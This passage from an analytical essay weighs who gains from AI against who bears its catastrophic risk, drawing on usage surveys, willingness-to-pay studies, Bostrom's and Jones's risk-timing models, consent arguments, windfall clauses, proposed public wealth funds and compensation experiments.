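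These figures may be too low. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports more than one billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* reports 950 million monthly users for Google's Gemini, and some of them presumably don't use ChatGPT. Even if the true number is twice Microsoft's, most working-age people don't use generative AI. Even fewer people use frontier models, since many free services run on weaker ones.

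AI use is much more common in the richer countries that Microsoft groups as the Global North. In the second quarter it reached 28.8 percent there and 16.2 percent in the Global South. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* put the first-quarter figures at 27.5 and 15.4 percent. The gap widened from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, but the ratio hardly changed because use grew by about 5 percent in both groups.

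Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity, an internet connection or digital skills. People who have access may still gain less from AI if they live in a poor country. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that weak infrastructure, management and institutions make it harder to turn AI into higher productivity and better public services. It also argues that developing countries can gain most from cheap tools adapted to local languages and needs. If so, much of their benefit may not require frontier models.

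The best estimates of what AI is worth to its users come from the United States. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 1,900 users in March 2026 whether they would give up all generative AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person got one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who refused each amount to estimate that users would need $124.50 a month on average, which comes to $172 billion a year for 115 million users.

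The median user would give up every chatbot for a month for about $11, while 12 percent of users turned down even $500. Frequent use was the strongest predictor of a high value, and using AI at work also mattered. Income was only weakly linked to that value, and the researchers detected no link with having a degree. Within the United States, the gains seem to depend more on how much people use AI than on how rich they are. The survey covered only users, and 44 percent of adults under 65 did not use generative AI. If we count their direct gain as zero, the median American adult gains almost nothing directly from it.

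These values give a rough estimate of the risk each party would accept. In the earlier example of a plant and its neighbours, each neighbour accepted a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of death for $100 a year. At that rate, a user who gets the median value of about $138 a year would accept a yearly risk of about 1 in 73,000, and one who gets the mean value of $1,494 would accept about 1 in 6,700. A non-user would accept no risk for a direct gain of zero.

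These thresholds are too generous for decisions about a new model, because they count the value of every chatbot already available. Someone deciding whether to release the next model should count only the improvement it brings. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* updates the estimate to $183 billion a year in July 2026, but all the growth since March came from new users. The average value per user fell slightly, even though companies kept releasing stronger models. The fall may be sampling noise, but the estimates give no sign that a typical user gains much from each new release.

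In other ways, the estimates may be too low. They leave out AI built into other products, business profits, and any effect on scientific discovery. People also answered a hypothetical question about giving up something they already had, and might have named different amounts if real money had been involved.

### What companies, owners and workers get

Users seem to have received most of the early gains. In slides published by Ivey Business School, Avinash Collis estimated that generative AI gave American users $97 billion of value in 2024, while companies earned about $7 billion from it. By this estimate, about 93 percent of the gain went to users. If companies keep the other 7 percent and bear a thousandth of the loss in a catastrophe, they would accept a chance of catastrophe 70 times as high as society would.

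But revenue is a poor measure of a company's gain. Computing is expensive, so a company can have large revenue and no profit. The comparison for 2026 is even less reliable, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared $172 billion of value to users in early 2026 with a forecast of $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer spending for 2025. That forecast leaves out what businesses pay and is now out of date. Advertising in ChatGPT alone reached a rate of $1 billion a year less than 200 days after OpenAI introduced the ads.

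There is much less evidence about ownership. ITdaily's *ChatGPT reaches 900 million weekly active users* reports that OpenAI was raising $110 billion in early 2026 from companies including Amazon, SoftBank and Nvidia. Anyone whose pension fund owns Amazon shares therefore has a very small indirect stake in OpenAI, but most people in poor countries own no shares. The same article put ChatGPT's paying subscribers at more than 50 million, or roughly one in 18 of its users. The rest gain something from using it for free, even though they own none of the company.

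For most people, wages matter more than shares, and researchers have so far found that AI has little effect on wages. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official pay records. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time, but the researchers found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent.

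AI may have affected employment before it affected pay. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations, while pay had changed little. Other causes may explain part of the fall, and both studies used data from before the AI agents of 2026, which can do much longer tasks. Still, some young workers may already be worse off because of AI, and a rise in the average wage would not make up for their losses.

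### Gains that have not arrived yet

The largest gains people hope for, such as new cures, mostly lie in the future. A person can include them in b after discounting them for the chance that they never come. Suppose a cure would be worth 0.05 of someone's remaining life. If there is a 20 percent chance that AI finds it in time and a 50 percent chance that this person could then get it, the expected gain is 0.005, which justifies a risk of about 0.5 percent. For someone whose country can't afford the drug, the chance of getting it might be 5 percent, and the acceptable risk falls to 0.05 percent. If AI gave nearly everyone a much longer life, the acceptable risks could be far higher.

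The person should also leave out cures that would arrive without the riskier model. If an existing model would lead to the same drug two years later, the riskier model makes the treatment available two years earlier. For someone who would otherwise die in those two years, that is worth as much as the cure itself.

Early owners of an AI company can profit from benefits that everyone else is still waiting for and may never get. If investors expect the company to cure cancer, its shares rise, and an employee may be able to sell some and buy a house. A cancer patient has to wait for the drug. If the cure never comes, the employee keeps the house and a later shareholder bears the loss.

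### Who expects to gain, and who is exposed?

In 2024 surveys, the American public was much less likely than AI experts to expect to gain from AI. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts whether AI would benefit or harm them personally. Among the experts, 76 percent expected to benefit and 15 percent expected harm. Among the public, 24 percent expected to benefit, 43 percent expected harm, and the rest were unsure.

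People decide what risks to accept based on how they expect AI to affect them. Those expectations may turn out to be wrong, and many people may have started using AI since then. Someone in the 43 percent who expects AI to harm them even without a catastrophe has no reason to accept any chance of one, while an expert who expects to benefit may find a small chance worth taking. The two can disagree about a safety limit even if they agree about the probability of catastrophe.

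In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated from 1 to 5 how vulnerable each group is to the risks of AI and how responsible it is for dealing with them. Vulnerability covered how much a group depends on or comes into contact with AI, and how badly it would suffer if something went wrong. Responsibility covered a group's duty to act, its ability to act, and its part in causing the harm.

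| Group | Typical vulnerability | Typical responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| People affected by AI, whether or not they use it | 4–5 | 2–3 |
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 3–4 | 4–5 |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | Not summarised | 4–5 |

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* calls this difference a "responsibility gap" and concludes that voluntary action by developers is not enough. The ratings follow partly from the definitions, since people whom AI affects only indirectly will seldom have caused the harm or have the skills to prevent it. The same gap exists in aviation, where passengers are vulnerable and engineers are responsible. The researchers argue more convincingly that aviation has compulsory standards, enforcement and liability to make the responsible parties act, while AI has few comparable mechanisms.

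The experts did not rate how much each group gains from AI, so their answers alone can't show a mismatch between gains and risks. They did rate the risk that AI concentrates power and distributes its benefits unfairly. On average, they gave this an 18 percent chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if organisations and governments take no further measures against AI risks, and 11 percent if they take practical, cost-effective ones. One expert said that "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits".

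We can't compare these percentages directly with the thresholds for extinction, because the experts defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which is about $12.50 for each person on Earth. They put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 at 21 percent without further measures. If every such catastrophe killed one million people at random, each person's risk would be about 1 in 190,000 a year, and an American who gets the median value from chatbots would accept it. If it killed 100 million, the risk would be about 1 in 1,900 a year, and even a user who gets the mean value would refuse. A person who gains nothing would refuse in both cases.

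### Which groups benefit now?

| Group | Benefit now | How firm is this? |
|---|---|---|
| Owners and senior staff of AI companies | Direct, and very large for some | The direction is clear, but there is little evidence on who owns how much |
| Frequent users, especially at work | Direct | Fairly firm for the United States, though it rests on hypothetical choices |
| Occasional users | Direct but small | Fairly firm for the United States, uncertain elsewhere |
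| Non-users in countries where AI use is common | Some, through doctors, employers and services that use it | Plausible but hardly measured |
| Non-users in countries where few people use AI | Little or none | Low use is well established, but indirect gains are unmeasured |
| People who have lost work to AI | None overall, or a loss | Early evidence, mostly about young workers in a few occupations |

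People can move between groups quickly. Someone in Seoul who started using a chatbot this year went from benefiting indirectly to benefiting directly, and the share of South Koreans who use AI rose from 37.1 to 40.6 percent in a single quarter. A person can also belong to two groups at once, like a laid-off illustrator who uses a chatbot to write job applications.

The table's most reliable distinction is between users and non-users, because companies can count users. The distinction between people who get some benefit and people who get none is the least reliable, because user counts don't include those who benefit through someone else. If a nurse used a chatbot to help hundreds of patients in a village where nobody else has internet access, Microsoft would count only the nurse as a user.

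## Is humanity in the position of a patient facing risky surgery?

The benefits of today's chatbots would justify only a very small risk of death. A cure for ageing would be worth far more, and the strongest case for taking a large risk with AI rests on the prospect of one. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has spent much of his career warning that AI might destroy humanity, makes this case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, to a heart operation.

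Bostrom thinks everyone alive is in a similar position to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without surgery, the patient might live several more months. The chance of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up. Surgery could kill the patient, or it could give them many more years in better health. About 170,000 people die every day, and the rest of us will die within decades unless something changes. Superintelligence might cure our diseases and reverse ageing, so giving it up would not make us safe. Bostrom therefore rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette, whose players could put the gun down and go on living.

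### How a 97 percent risk can lengthen life

In his simplest model, Bostrom compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that medicine developed with superintelligence could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 percent, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. People would then live another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

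If the launch kills everyone with probability x, the average person can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years. That is more than 40 years as long as

x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The acceptance threshold also gives 97 percent, because the gain of 1,360 years is 34 times the 40 years at stake, and 34 ÷ 35 is about 0.97.

The result depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If success gave them 60 more years instead of 40, the highest worthwhile risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If those years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be 67 percent.

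In the simple model every year of life is worth the same, but most people probably don't value years equally. Bostrom notes that few of us would accept a coin toss that either doubled our remaining life or ended it at once, although in the model it is an even bet. His later models use a formula from health economics in which each additional year adds less value than the one before. Applying this formula to the simple model lowers the coin-toss threshold from 50 to 40 percent, the 33 percent threshold to 26 and the 97 percent threshold to 93. Nobody knows whether a formula based on ordinary lifespans still works for people who expect to live for centuries.

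### Operating now or waiting for a better surgeon

A patient can also put off an operation until surgeons get better at it. Bostrom's next model allows for this by letting safety research reduce the risk over time. The average person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during each year of waiting.

Suppose research cuts the risk by a tenth every year. If the risk is now 50 percent, a year's delay lowers it by five percentage points. The delay loses only about 1.25 points, because 2.5 percent of people die that year and half of them would have lived to get the cure without the delay. At a risk of 10 percent, a year's delay gains one point and loses 2.25. The gain and loss are equal at a risk of about 19 percent, so people who start at 50 percent should wait about nine years, and people who start at 20 percent should wait eight months.

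Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. Life after success is twice as good, people discount future years by 3 percent a year, and additional years are worth progressively less. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best waiting times:

| Yearly cut in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
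| 1% | Launch now | 4 days | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |

The risk can still be very high when the wait is over. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, people who start with a 50 percent risk should launch when it falls to about 21 percent. If research halves the risk each year, they should launch at about 4 percent.

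Another version assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario the system already exists, and the risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first few months, then 25 percent for a year, then more slowly. The best pause is about four months if the risk starts at 5 percent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent or more. After 1.3 years, a risk of 50 percent would still be about 26 percent. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then pausing before using it widely.

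Bostrom offers this only as a possible practical implication and says that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. Nobody can set the launch date at will. A badly run pause might move the work to less careful countries or into military programmes, or might become a permanent ban. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom added that he wouldn't defend the paper's central assumption, that only people alive today count, as the correct moral view.

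The FDA accepts less risk from a drug when patients have a safer alternative, and the same reasoning applies here. If ordinary medicine or weaker AI slowed ageing first, people would lose less by waiting longer for superintelligence. Bostrom tests an extreme case in which the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as the system exists, before anyone launches it. In the scenario above, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the starting risk is 50 percent, and from 6.3 to 18 years if it is 80 percent.

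### Why the old, the sick and the poor might want to hurry

The best launch date depends on how long a person has left to live. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, if research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, someone with eight years left should want a launch as soon as the risk falls to 54 percent, because they will probably die if they wait for it to fall much further. Someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 13 percent.

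People whose lives are hard also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom concludes that the old, sick, poor and miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than the healthy and comfortable. A government that gave extra weight to the worst-off would therefore launch sooner. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

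Bostrom considers the view that a life is complete at about 70, which would favour a later launch because older people have already had their share, while an early launch could deprive the young of theirs. He rejects this view because much of what makes old age unattractive, such as illness and loneliness, might disappear after a successful launch. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

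If the poor and the sick have the most to gain from AI, a strict limit that delays treatment hurts them most. This seriously challenges the idea that such a limit protects people who gain little from AI. But the poor and the sick gain only if they get the treatment. Bostrom notes that the leading country's citizens might benefit more than others, and that participants in a successful launch might get outsized profits and glory. He leaves these questions outside the paper's scope.

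### Who would get the cure?

The simple model can be extended to include access. Suppose that, if the launch succeeds, a person gets the treatment with probability a and otherwise lives the usual 40 years. The launch then raises that person's life expectancy if

x < 1 − 40/(1,400a + 40(1 − a)).

The table shows the result, along with the same calculation for a treatment that gives people 60 years instead of 1,400.

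| Chance of getting the treatment | Threshold if treated people live 1,400 more years | Threshold if they live 60 more years |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 97% | 33% |
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 20% |
| 1 in 10 | 77% | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 25% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 0.05% |
| None | 0 | 0 |

If the treatment is as good as Bostrom supposes, even a 1 in 10 chance of getting it justifies an enormous risk. Only people who are almost sure to miss out would want a low limit on the risk. If the treatment adds only 20 years of life, the chance of getting it matters much more, and a person with a 1 in 10 chance should refuse any risk above about 5 percent.

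Late access is much better than none, at least for the average person. Someone who had to wait 20 years for the 1,400-year treatment would have a 61 percent chance of living to receive it, and their threshold would still be 95 percent. An 85-year-old would probably die waiting, so the people with the best reason to want an early launch are also the most likely to lose out if the treatment spreads slowly. Combination drugs for HIV reached patients in rich countries from 1996, but most Africans who needed them waited at least another decade, and many died before getting them.

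It also matters whether people know in advance who will be treated. If everyone has the same 1 in 10 chance, everyone's threshold is 77 percent. If a known tenth of the population will be treated, that group's threshold is 97 percent and everyone else's is zero, because for them the launch is like having risky surgery to cure somebody else. Average life expectancy is the same in both cases, so a calculation based on it gives the same result for both.

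### More money or more life

Bostrom's model counts years of life, adjusted for quality. In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks how much risk people should take for money as well as for longer life, comparing AI-driven growth with the danger of extinction. The figures here come from the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023).

In the first model, AI makes people 10 percent richer every year but carries a 1 percent yearly chance of killing everyone. Jones says the 1 percent is made up. He estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, roughly six times what that person spends in a year. The expected loss from one more year of AI is therefore 1 percent × 6, or 6 percent of a year's spending. This is less than the 10 percent gain, so in this model the risk is worth taking.

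As people get richer, they value life more relative to extra money. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly spending. If each doubling of income halves the value of an extra dollar, they should stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have run a 33 percent risk of extinction. If each doubling cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, they should stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, they should never start, because the risk is as bad as losing 12 percent of their spending each year, which is more than the 10 percent they gain from growth.

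The second model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk at the start. If humanity survives, AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. It may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Value of an extra dollar after income doubles | Highest acceptable risk for growth alone | If AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About a half | 35% | 57% |
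| A quarter | 4.9% | 29% |
| An eighth | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even growth that made people infinitely rich would justify a risk of only 7.1 percent in the middle row and 2.6 percent in the bottom one, because there is a limit to how much money can improve a life. That limit doesn't apply to living longer. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction are "in the same units", since both change a person's chance of staying alive.

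In Jones's model, everyone gets the same growth and the same lower death rate. Someone in the middle row who is sure to share in the growth but has only a 1 in 10 chance of getting the better medicine should accept a risk of at most about 8 percent. That is much closer to the 4.9 percent for growth alone than to the 29 percent for people who are sure of both.

People may also differ in how much they value extra money. *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (Gilson, 2024) quotes Jones's concern that AI entrepreneurs may be more willing to gamble than the average person. Jones also expects poorer countries to accept more risk than rich ones, because an extra thousand dollars means more to someone who has little. This agrees with Bostrom's view of the poor, and it too holds only if the money reaches them.

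### Risking everyone or killing most people

A commenter on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper raised an objection. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97 percent of people, chosen at random, and to give the other 3 percent 1,400 more years each. Average remaining life would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people have now. Under the simple model, this plan is therefore exactly as good as a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Bostrom writes in a footnote that the risk can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Almost anyone would find the plan horrifying. Yet anyone who cares about the future at all would find the gamble with everyone's lives even worse, because the plan at least leaves survivors who can have children.

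Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only what raises life expectancy, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, and that it leaves out many things his later models include. He added that killing a random group of people may be morally different from letting technology progress, and that a lottery gives everyone equal chances but leads to very unequal outcomes.

The first part of the reply is fair, but the later models still have the problem. A launch at a 21 percent risk still gives each person the same prospects as a plan to kill about a fifth of humanity, or roughly 1.6 billion people. The distinction between killing people and letting technology progress may excuse a government that fails to ban superintelligence. It is a weaker excuse for a company that launches one, because the launch would be the company's own act.

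Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people. He acknowledges that many people would not, and that a model based on their view might allow less risk.

Comparing who gains with who is at risk doesn't settle this disagreement. In both the plan and the gamble, everyone has the same chance of death and the same chance of a long life, so beforehand the people who could gain are also the people at risk. Anyone who thinks one is worse than the other must have another reason, such as a rule against killing or a wish for humanity to survive.

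### Nobody has asked the patient

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that the surgery comparison gives the patient's own preferences no role and leaves the decision to a utilitarian planner. People may want their children to have happy lives, or the world not to end, and a count of healthy years doesn't capture these preferences. Bostrom answered that a patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the options, and that it is useful whoever ought to decide about AI. This is a reasonable defence of the paper, but it means the analysis alone can't justify launching superintelligence, just as good odds don't justify a surgeon operating without the patient's consent.

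Consent is central to Olle Häggström's argument in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge with a family in the back seat, which would save five minutes but have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse, but at least the driver asks. Häggström argues that the head of an AI company risks eight billion lives and has asked hardly any of those people.

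The taxi story understates Bostrom's case because five minutes is a trivial gain. If a passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal, the family might well tell the driver to jump, though they would still expect to be asked first.

Häggström doesn't require everyone to agree, a requirement that would lead to the stalemates Hansson warned of. But Hansson, whom he cites, also thinks that consent shouldn't be called informed consent unless people have a right to opt out. Häggström therefore proposes democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In August 2025, he saw nothing like this happening.

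In *Full speed ahead!*, a response to Bostrom's paper, Häggström criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent, and calls the consent of a solid majority of the world's population the least we should ask for. He predicts that most people would reject even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, but this is a guess. People with multiple sclerosis were willing to accept more risk than their drug seemed to carry, though their limit was well under 1 percent a year.

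Majority consent would make a launch more legitimate, but some people would still bear the risk without sharing the gains. Suppose 60 percent of people were sure to get a cure and 40 percent were sure not to. The majority could vote to accept a 90 percent risk of extinction and be right about its own interests, while the minority would face the same risk with no benefit.

People would also have to know how many times they were agreeing to take the risk, since a patient who agrees to one operation hasn't agreed to repeat it. Häggström discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2 percent chance that continued AI development leads to extinction. If companies instead treated 2 percent as acceptable for each new model, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 releases that each carried that risk.

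### Children and people not yet born

Parents can consent to surgery that their child needs, but it is less clear that a child needs superintelligence. A healthy ten-year-old in a rich country has a yearly risk of death of about 0.01 percent, which is lower than the 0.07 percent that Bostrom assumes after a successful launch. That child can therefore wait for years with almost no loss in the chance of survival, while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. Few parents would agree to a risky heart operation now for a disease that will appear in 50 years, when surgeons will probably be better. Waiting is much more dangerous for a child with an incurable cancer.

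Children also lose something when their grandparents die, and grandparents may accept a later launch for the children's sake. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. They might in a loving family, but a childless 80-year-old billionaire doesn't have grandchildren as a reason to accept a later launch.

The surgery comparison is weakest for future generations. Every person alive will die without some new treatment, but humanity isn't known to be dying and has outlived every earlier generation. Bostrom points out that humanity does face other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and war, which superintelligence might reduce. But he leaves both that benefit and the interests of future people out of his calculations, setting them aside for later work.

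Even a little concern for future people can delay the best launch date considerably. In the simplest timing model, the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. People who care only about their own life expectancy should launch after about nine years, when the risk is 19 percent. Another commenter suggests considering people who would give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. They could wait almost 20 years, and the risk would fall to about 6 percent.

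Extinction is harder to call unfair to people not yet born, because they would never exist to bear a risk for someone else's gain. Counting them requires a different argument, such as that more happy lives make the world better. Häggström shows how easily such an argument can outweigh every other consideration. Using an older estimate by Bostrom of 10 million billion future people on Earth, a one in a million chance of extinction amounts to 10 billion expected deaths. Häggström considers this an impractical detour, because the threat to people alive today is reason enough to act.

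Concern for future generations can also raise the acceptable risk. In the middle row of results from Jones's second model, with infinite wealth, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if AI brings only money. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too.

That result assumes that the longer lives will never come unless people take the risk now. If slower and safer research would produce the same medicine 50 years later, people born a century from now would lose nothing by the delay. The harm would fall almost entirely on people alive today, above all on those already old or ill.

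## Can sharing the gains or paying for the risk justify a higher tolerance?

People who would miss out on a cure for ageing could receive money instead. If they object to bearing a risk for no gain, a large enough payment should resolve their objection, and a regulator could then tolerate more risk. The Kaldor–Hicks test requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, whereas several recent proposals would make AI companies actually pay.

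An AI developer can promise in advance to share its earnings, pay people for being exposed to a risk, or compensate them after they are harmed. These options differ in whether the people at risk also benefit and whether the developer becomes more careful.

| Remedy | Does the person at risk gain? | Does the developer want less risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the gains | Yes, if AI succeeds and the money reaches them | Somewhat, because the owners keep less of the prize |
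| Paying for exposure | Yes, whether or not harm follows | Only if the payment rises with the risk |
| Paying after harm | No, at best they get back what they lost | Yes, up to the amount the developer can pay |

### The windfall clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise to donate part of any enormous future profits to benefit humanity. A company would sign before it had a serious prospect of earning such profits. One of their reasons is that, without such a promise, a few companies could keep the money even though "humanity at large will have borne the risk" of the technology that earned it.

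The donation works like an income tax with brackets, except that the brackets depend on the company's profit as a share of the world's annual economic output.

| Part of the profit, as a share of world output | Share donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.41 trillion and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, for a total of $488 billion. Divided among ten billion people, that is about $49 each.

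The clause would raise very little at today's profits. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company that earned $200 billion would exceed the threshold of 0.1 percent of world output by $80 billion. It would donate 1 percent of that excess, or about ten cents for each person on Earth.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that companies have reason to sign a promise to share their gains because its expected cost is low. They estimate that for a company with a 1 percent chance in 2019 of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, the promise would cost about $650 million in present value, some 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. But the promise is worth no more to the people at risk than it costs the company, and $650 million divided among everyone alive in 2019 is about eight cents each.

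The clause would make the developer slightly more cautious. In the 2060 example, the owners give up almost 10 percent of their profit. The AI company in the earlier example would now accept about 20 times society's risk instead of 22 times.

The windfall clause binds only companies that sign it, and O'Keefe and colleagues worry that signatories might avoid paying through loopholes or creative accounting. They concede that a tax might be better overall. But the clause has two advantages over a tax. It needs only the consent of individual companies, and it can send money abroad. Sending money abroad matters a great deal when the risk crosses borders, because governments seldom tax their own companies to pay foreigners.

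### Public wealth funds and stakes in AI companies

In 2026, American politicians and AI companies proposed giving the public a share of the companies. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* quotes OpenAI's call for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake, including those who own no shares. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "early and exploratory", so they don't commit OpenAI to anything. According to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also suggested that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to American public funds.

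President Trump also planned to discuss public stakes with AI companies, but as of June 2026 there was no legal mechanism for such stakes (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). The government already owned shares in Intel and IBM. Income from such holdings goes to the government with no specified use, and an analysis in Fortune (2026) found no rule that would direct income from AI shares to people harmed by AI.

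The most detailed proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax that the largest AI companies would pay by handing over half their stock (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Fortune (2026) reports that the tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. The senator's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, so a 5 percent annual dividend would be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American.

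In July, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a survey in which 69 percent supported forcing the companies to transfer half their stock. But Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse in January 2027 unless it does. In October, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described AI wealth funds as ideas that politicians and think tanks were pitching. So the 2026 proposals are still promises at most, and none of them requires a company to pay anyone.

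If the bill passed, private owners would keep only half the gains from success but would still die in an extinction. Our example company's owners would then accept 11 times the risk society would accept, instead of 22 times. The effect disappears for smaller disasters that cost the company only money, because the public fund would also bear half of that loss.

The dividend would go only to Americans, who are about one in 24 of the people human extinction would kill. The same $350 billion would come to about $43 each if it were shared among everyone on Earth.

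### Paying a village to accept nuclear waste

In 1993, when the Swiss government needed somewhere to bury low- and intermediate-level nuclear waste, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee interviewed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, the village near the proposed site (*The Cost of Price Incentives*, 1997). They asked whether each person would vote to accept the repository, then asked again, adding that parliament would pay every resident about $2,200, $4,400 or $6,500 a year.

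Support fell from 50.8 percent without payment to 24.6 percent with it. The size of the offer made no significant difference. When the researchers raised it to as much as $8,700 for people who had refused, only one changed their mind. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) also reports a second survey of 206 residents, in which support fell from 41.0 to 27.4 percent.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explained the fall as crowding out, in which a payment displaces a motive people already had. A villager who would accept the waste as a duty to the country may not want to do it for money. But the same people answered both questions, so some may have changed their answer because being asked again with an offer of money made them suspicious.

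A later agreement complicates the result. According to Année politique suisse, a chronicle of Swiss politics, the 1994 deal promised the village 3.5 million francs a year for 40 years, and the canton's electricity company free power worth about the same amount. Wolfenschiessen had roughly 2,000 residents and the canton, Nidwalden, about 35,000, so the deal was worth around 1,750 francs a year per villager but only around 100 per resident of the canton.

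*Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg* reports that 63 percent of the village's voters agreed to host the company that would build the repository, but 52.5 percent of the canton's voters rejected the project in June 1995. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the canton rejected a smaller version in 2002 by 57.5 percent, although the village, which would have gained financially, was again in favour. The canton had lost its veto by the time of a 2011 vote, in which opposition was nearly 80 percent, according to World Nuclear News' *Local voters in favour of new Swiss plant*.

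So the people with the most to gain were the most willing to accept the repository, even though they lived closest to it. The acceptance threshold would predict this, but the survey seemed to show the opposite. One difference is that the real money went to the village as a whole rather than to each resident, which may have felt less like a bribe.

Later experiments disagree as well. Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, asked about 7,000 German households how they would vote on a new power line nearby. They randomly offered some households €100, €250 or €500 a year, told others that their community would get the same amount per household to spend on nature conservation, and mentioned no payment to a third group. Personal payments lowered support, while community payments had no significant effect.

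Because each household voted only once, being asked twice can't explain this result. Simora and colleagues model a payment as having two effects on support, which they add together. It gives people who will be paid more reason to want the project, but it may also weaken their public spirit, and support falls if the second effect is larger. They also suggest that an offer of money may alert people to dangers they hadn't thought about. In that case refusing may be sensible, since the offer has raised both the person's gain and their estimate of the risk. Offering everyone money for the risk of extinction would probably alarm many people.

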